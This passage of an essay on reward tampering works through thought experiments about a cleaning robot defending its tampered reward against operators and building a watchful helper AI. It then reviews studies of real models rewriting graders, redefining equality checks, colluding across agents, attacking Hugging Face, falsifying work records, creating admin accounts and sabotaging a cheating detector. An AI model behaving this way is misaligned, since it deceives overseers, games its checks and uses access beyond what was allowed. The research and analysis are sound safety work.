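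Richens and colleagues show that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in the same environment. Suppose a light in the corridor is on whenever the technician is there. A robot can plan well in the unchanged office without knowing whether the light causes the technician to come or the technician causes the light to turn on. But if the technician removes the bulb, a robot that believes the light is the cause will wrongly expect the technician to stop visiting.

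An intelligent opponent would look for this kind of mistake, whereas a pipe leaks regardless of whether anyone is watching. Suppose the room has ten ways in and the robot watches nine of them. Someone who picks an entrance at random gets past it 10% of the time, but someone who knows which entrance it ignores gets past it every time. The defense also changes the risks. If the operators see the robot guarding the door, the window becomes the greater danger, even if people rarely used it before. So the robot has to model what its opponents know about its blind spots.

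This makes a broad model much more valuable for defending against people than against accidents. But the theorems describe what an agent must know to do well reliably and don't guarantee that it will learn it, so a tampering agent with a narrow model could fail to defend its reward.

Some defenses reduce how much the agent has to know. A backup battery protects a robot from losing power to a storm, a blown fuse or a technician at the switch, so the robot needn't estimate the chance of each. It still has to know that losing power would end its reward and that the battery works. An agent with plenty of resources could rely on general protection like this, but one that could guard against only a single threat would have to know which threat to choose.

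### Dangers the agent never checks again

A defender may also keep a false belief because testing it looks too dangerous. Ring and Orseau argue this for their survival agent by imagining an environment with two actions. Action 1 is always safe, while action 0 deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. Once the agent thinks this environment likely enough, it never chooses action 0 again. If the environment later changes so that action 0 becomes harmless or useful, the agent never finds out.

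For the cleaning robot, action 0 might be opening a cupboard with a faulty switch that cuts its power for one step. Suppose an electrician has since repaired the switch and left a spare battery inside, which would give the robot 50 more steps of reward. The robot thinks there is a 1% chance of this. Opening the cupboard then has an expected gain of 0.5 steps and an expected loss of 0.99, so the robot leaves it shut. It would open the cupboard if it thought the chance was 2%. If the fault could end its reward permanently, it would need to be much more confident that the switch had been repaired.

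Leaving the cupboard shut is the robot's best choice given what it believes, even though a true belief would be worth 50 steps to it. An agent can therefore have a use for the truth but no acceptable way to get it. This could also affect an agent's beliefs about people. An agent that thinks its operators will switch it off as soon as it reveals what it has done might never test whether they would rather negotiate.

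Ring and Orseau's argument shows only that this happens in some environments. An agent that could watch the electrician from across the room, or send a cheap machine to open the cupboard, could learn safely.

### Leaving the watching to a helper

The machine that opens the cupboard could also watch for threats. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about AI risk, argues that laziness wouldn't make a very capable AI safe. A lazy person might create a hard-working servant, given the chance, and never work again, and a lazy AI could likewise build an AI that wasn't lazy. An agent that has to blind itself to get its reward has a similar reason to build a helper, like the one in Cohen's argument, to keep watch in its place.

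This would help some tampering agents more than others. A robot that has overwritten only its reward number can still see the door and may not need help. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker would gain much more, because it would no longer have to choose between watching for danger and making easy predictions.

Suppose the robot faces a risk of 1% per step if it keeps watch itself, and a good helper would cut that to 0.1%. At γ = 0.99, its expected discounted reward is about 50 without the helper and 91 with it. If a bad helper would end the reward at once, the robot should build one only if it is more than about 55% sure that the helper will be good. With a helper, the robot no longer needs to know much about pipes, but it does need to judge correctly whether the helper will be good.

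A helper's behavior may be the hardest thing for the robot to predict correctly. A helper that works for reward might tamper with its own inputs too, as Cohen expects of AI guards, and stop watching. To prevent this, the robot would have to give the helper a goal that depends on what actually happens to the robot's reward. The robot's designers failed at the same kind of problem when they tried to make it care about the floor. A more capable robot might solve it, but it can't assume that it will.

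If the helper does work, the first agent's beliefs about the outside world can become false without endangering its reward, provided that the helper doesn't take orders from it. A blind robot might come to believe there are no threats and tell the helper to shut down to save electricity. The robot should therefore give up the power to stop the helper before it covers its own lens.

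## What tampering by trained AI systems shows so far

Researchers have now watched real AI systems tamper with the programs that score them. There is plenty of evidence that trained systems do this, and the results also bear on whether they understand the scorer well enough to tamper with it. There is very little evidence about whether they would act to keep what they gain.

An early case comes from Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024). Researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks it could game, starting with flattery, and then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. It altered that code in 45 of 32,768 trials. In 7 of those it also altered the tests that might have exposed the change.

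### Models that grade themselves

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, by David Africa and Hans Ting, begins with a formal condition under which an agent earns more by controlling its reward than by doing the task. Rewards range from 0 to 1. In every state, the agent can take a tampering action that always brings a reward of 1, and no honest action brings an expected reward above some limit *r*, which is less than 1.

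The best policy is then to tamper at every step. Tampering forever gives a total of 1/(1 − γ), the most any policy can get. An agent that acts honestly for one step gets at most *r* for that step and at best the maximum from then on, so its total is at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ). This is at least 1 − *r* less than it would get by tampering forever. With *r* at 0.8, each honest step lowers the agent's total from that step on by at least 0.2.

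The proof assumes that nobody can ever take the tampering action away, so it leaves out the threat that Cohen's argument depends on. With a 1% risk per step of losing all later reward, tampering would be worth about 50 at γ = 0.99, less than the 80 an honest agent would get from a safe reward of 0.8 per step.

To test the prediction, Africa and Ting trained two small open language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. They ran each task in three versions:

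- In the *control* version, the reward measured how good the answer was.
- In the *honest* version, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward ignored the grade.
- In the *self-grade* version, the model's grade was its reward.

The honest and self-grade versions used the same instructions, so any difference between them came from the grade's control over the reward.

The clearest result came from Llama on summarization. In the self-grade version, its reward climbed to about 0.95, but its score for overlap with a reference summary stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control version. Its summaries were much worse than ordinary training would have made them, though the model seems to have failed to improve rather than lost a skill it had.

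The gap between the grade a model gave itself and its actual accuracy was about 0.92 on summarization and 0.20 on film reviews. Part of the summarization gap was overconfidence, since the gap was still about 0.55 when the grade had no effect on the reward. On the other two tasks, there was almost no inflation under that condition. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right, so tampering doesn't always stop a model from doing the task.

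Once a model gives itself a 1 every time, training no longer favors one behavior over another, which helps to explain the poor summaries. This is close to the harmless failure that Manheim expected.

The experiment provides little evidence about accurate world models, because this kind of tampering hardly requires one. A model that had learned only to write a high number would do as well as one that understood the whole setup. Nobody tried to take the high grades away during the 500 rounds of training, so the models never had to protect them.

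### A button that removes every need

An agent can also become idle without deciding that nothing else is worth doing. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) gave small learning agents three needs: to see new things, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows with time. The agent's discomfort is the sum of the squares of its needs, so it starts at 0.75. The agent gains reward when its discomfort falls and loses reward when its discomfort rises. It can also get a reward of up to 1 for doing its task, such as fetching a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. Some of the agents had an extra button that set all three needs to zero.

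Pressing the button at the start earns 0.75. The needs then have to grow again before another press earns anything, and their growth takes away as much as the next press gives back, so pressing alone can never earn more than 0.75 in total. The best plan is to press once or twice and also do the task. On all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, such a plan was worth at least 1.46.

The agents didn't find it. With the button, they learned the key-and-door task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. On a second task, they succeeded in none of 20 runs with the button and all 20 without it. They collected a reward of about 0.7, nearly all of it from the button, and kept choosing actions almost at random. When Metoyer penalized each press by 0.1, they learned the key-and-door task in all 20 runs. With a penalty of 0.01, they learned it in only 3.

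These agents satisfied themselves and stopped making progress, but this doesn't support the harmless view. They stopped because they had learned badly, and a better learner with the same reward would have pressed the button and gone on working.

The agents kept their needs low as those needs grew back. Under the same training settings, they pressed the button on about 6% of steps when the needs grew slowly and 27% when they grew quickly, while random choice would have given 14%. The agents only had to counter this steady growth, and nothing in the grid could disable the button.

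### Frontier models and their scorers

Large language models tamper in ways that take much more knowledge. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, gave OpenAI's o3 and other models long programming tasks with automatic scorers. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and about 30% on another. On one task it cheated every time. METR suspects the difference between the two sets is partly because the model could read the whole scoring program in the second, though those tasks may also have been harder.

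METR counts several kinds of cheating as reward hacking, some of which are tampering in the narrow sense. In one case, o3 replaced its grading program with one that always reported success. In another, it redefined "equal" so that any comparison with the right answer came out true. When asked to write a very fast program, it found the correct answer that the scorer had already computed, returned it, and switched off part of the timing.

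To do this, o3 had to know where the scorer kept its answer and how it measured time, but not how to solve the problem. The cleaning robot's useful knowledge shifts in a similar way, from the dirt to the technician.

o3's assumptions weren't always accurate. On one task, it often assumed that the answers were within reach and wrote code to read them, but there were none. METR still counted this as reward hacking because it looked like behavior the model had learned from cheating in training.

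The model also seemed to know that people would object. METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan for the fast program fitted the user's intentions, and it answered "no" each time. Asking o3 to use methods the designer had probably intended didn't reduce its cheating. In METR figures reproduced in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), o3's first response included a plan to cheat in 16 of 20 attempts at one task without this request and in 19 of 20 with it. That difference is too small to show that the request increased cheating.

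METR's tests gave o3 no reward, as METR points out, because the scores went to the testers and were not used in training. So o3's cheating came from its training, and the model had no ongoing reward to protect. It generally described what it was doing quite openly, though METR worries that punishing models for cheating would teach them to hide it.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that researchers failed to get high rates of reward hacking in any training run they could feasibly study. Some of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a correct program, with bugs that a weak checker missed.

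### A check that didn't exist

The largest known case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a specific weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. Many of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

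METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,300 records of what the agents did and thought. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. Submitting it would have earned full marks, but they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Their model of the scorer was wrong. OpenAI had included no such check, and the agents spent days trying to get around it.

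The agents' mistake was reasonable. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* pointed out that the test's public materials contain a check of this kind. The agents had apparently assumed that OpenAI was using it.

This is a real example of a tampering agent missing out on reward because of a false belief. A correct belief about the scorer would have let the agent pass immediately, but finding out how the scorer worked was risky because each agent could submit only once, and submitting ended its run. The cleaning robot had the same problem with the cupboard it would not risk opening.

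The agents partly overcame this by working as a group. Some that had little chance of success left arranged for information about the scoring to reach the others, then ended their own runs. One of these attempts revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Another agent considered interfering with its own scoring but dropped the idea, because it estimated that interference would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20% of spoiling its result.

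METR also looked at why agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of 100 that joined around the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in learning about the scorer or getting access to it, and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Learning about the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. An AI model classified the motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check its work in detail. They also relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, and about 5% of the agents ran on that same model. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, but how the agents spent their time also shows their interest in the scorer.

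### Passing, finishing or helping

OpenAI interprets the incident differently. Its technical report describes the agents as looking for solutions, and attributes their behavior to impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. Agents with a task they could do apparently had much less reason to join in.

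That fits the idea that the agents were simply trying to finish. It fits less well with the idea that they were looking for solutions, because many were already confident that their task had none. But the two explanations overlap, because another agent's records might contain both a solution and clues about the scoring.

"Finishing" could also mean either finding a working break-in or getting a passing score here. An agent that wanted to find a working break-in could have reported that the task was impossible. These agents kept looking for a way to pass tasks they believed nobody could do, so they wanted the passing score. In practice, that is hard to distinguish from seeking reward, even if the agents had no interest in the reward number itself.

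Some of the agents' behavior fits neither motive. Agents gave up their own chance of passing to get information for others. Several reasoned that their chance was close to zero anyway, but at least one agreed to end its run with a very large budget left. An agent that cared only about the reward for its own run would have gained nothing from this. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate with one another through an official tool, and thinks the habit spread from that training.

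OpenAI also found that cheating had increased during the training runs for the main model. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it exactly and received a reward, which made similar behavior more likely.

Training can therefore teach a model to cheat without anyone knowing what goal the cheating serves, and the tests by Højmark and colleagues answer only part of that question. Asking the model may not help either. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a model that responded to almost any question about reward by speculating at length about what the testers wanted it to think they wanted, and its reasoning would support nearly any interpretation.

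### Signs of defense

Many of the ExploitGym agents tried to hide what they had done. At least 20% showed a clear interest in altering the record of their work. About 7% of the records contain false entries, all of which were small, obvious tests. The agents were almost always trying to deceive the automatic scorer, and rarely people. They were protecting a passing score they hoped to get, whereas the wireheaded agent in Cohen's argument protects a reward it already has.

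One agent came closer to that when it considered keeping a method to itself until after using it, partly because wide use might lead to a fix. Others did little when they lost access. After Hugging Face shut them out, some noticed and decided to wait until their access came back.

OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, so some agents had gained powerful access that could have outlasted a single run. Nothing published shows that the models created the accounts to protect a score. METR's investigation covered events only up to July 13, and one of the investigators said in the forum discussion that they hadn't examined the ends of the agents' runs. An attempt to hold on to a reward might well have appeared there.

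Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in production training is more suggestive. Researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training where those methods worked, and it learned to cheat. When they later asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs.

The model's sabotage of the cheating detector seems more likely to have come from what it had learned about the kind of system it was than from an attempt to defend its reward, though it looked very much like the latter. The sabotage brought the model no reward, and it appeared together with other bad behavior that had nothing to do with detectors. In another version, the training instructions allowed cheating. The model cheated as before, but most of the other bad behavior disappeared. Permission to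 cheat in training wouldn't make a detector any less of a threat to an agent that wanted to keep collecting reward.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a trained system protects a tampered reward over a long period. Metoyer's grid would be a good place to test this.

Suppose a button fixes the agent's reward at 1 per step. An inspector has a 1% chance of coming at each step, and a light goes on just before each visit. If the inspector gets in, the button is disconnected permanently and the agent gets no further reward. The agent can keep the inspector out by closing a door, but it gives up one step's reward each time. Over 200 steps, an agent that ignores the inspector would collect about 87 on average, and one that closes the door whenever the light goes on would collect about 198. That difference is large enough for a learning agent to notice.

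The experimenters could then test what the agent still keeps track of. After it has pressed the button, they could replace the light with a sound, and separately move the key and the door from its original task. If Cohen and colleagues are right, the agent should learn the new signal and ignore the new layout. On the harmless view, it should ignore both.

An agent that failed to close the door might just be a poor learner, like Metoyer's. To rule this out, the experimenters would have the same kind of agent protect an honestly earned reward from the same inspector. They could also send a visitor who replaces the agent's program but leaves the button working and the reward unchanged. An agent that let this visitor in but kept the inspector out would be defending its reward rather than its own survival. A further version, in which the button also blanks out the agent's view, would show whether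 the agent ever gives up some reward to look for the light.

With language models, the experimenters would have to give the model real reward during training, because it has none to lose in an ordinary test. They would also have to keep the model from recognizing the experiment, which is getting harder.

Even an agent that closed the door perfectly might only have formed a habit over thousands of visits. A harder test would use a threat it had never met, such as a notice on the wall that the power will go off at step 150. To prepare in time, the agent would have to read the notice and work out how a power cut would affect its reward.
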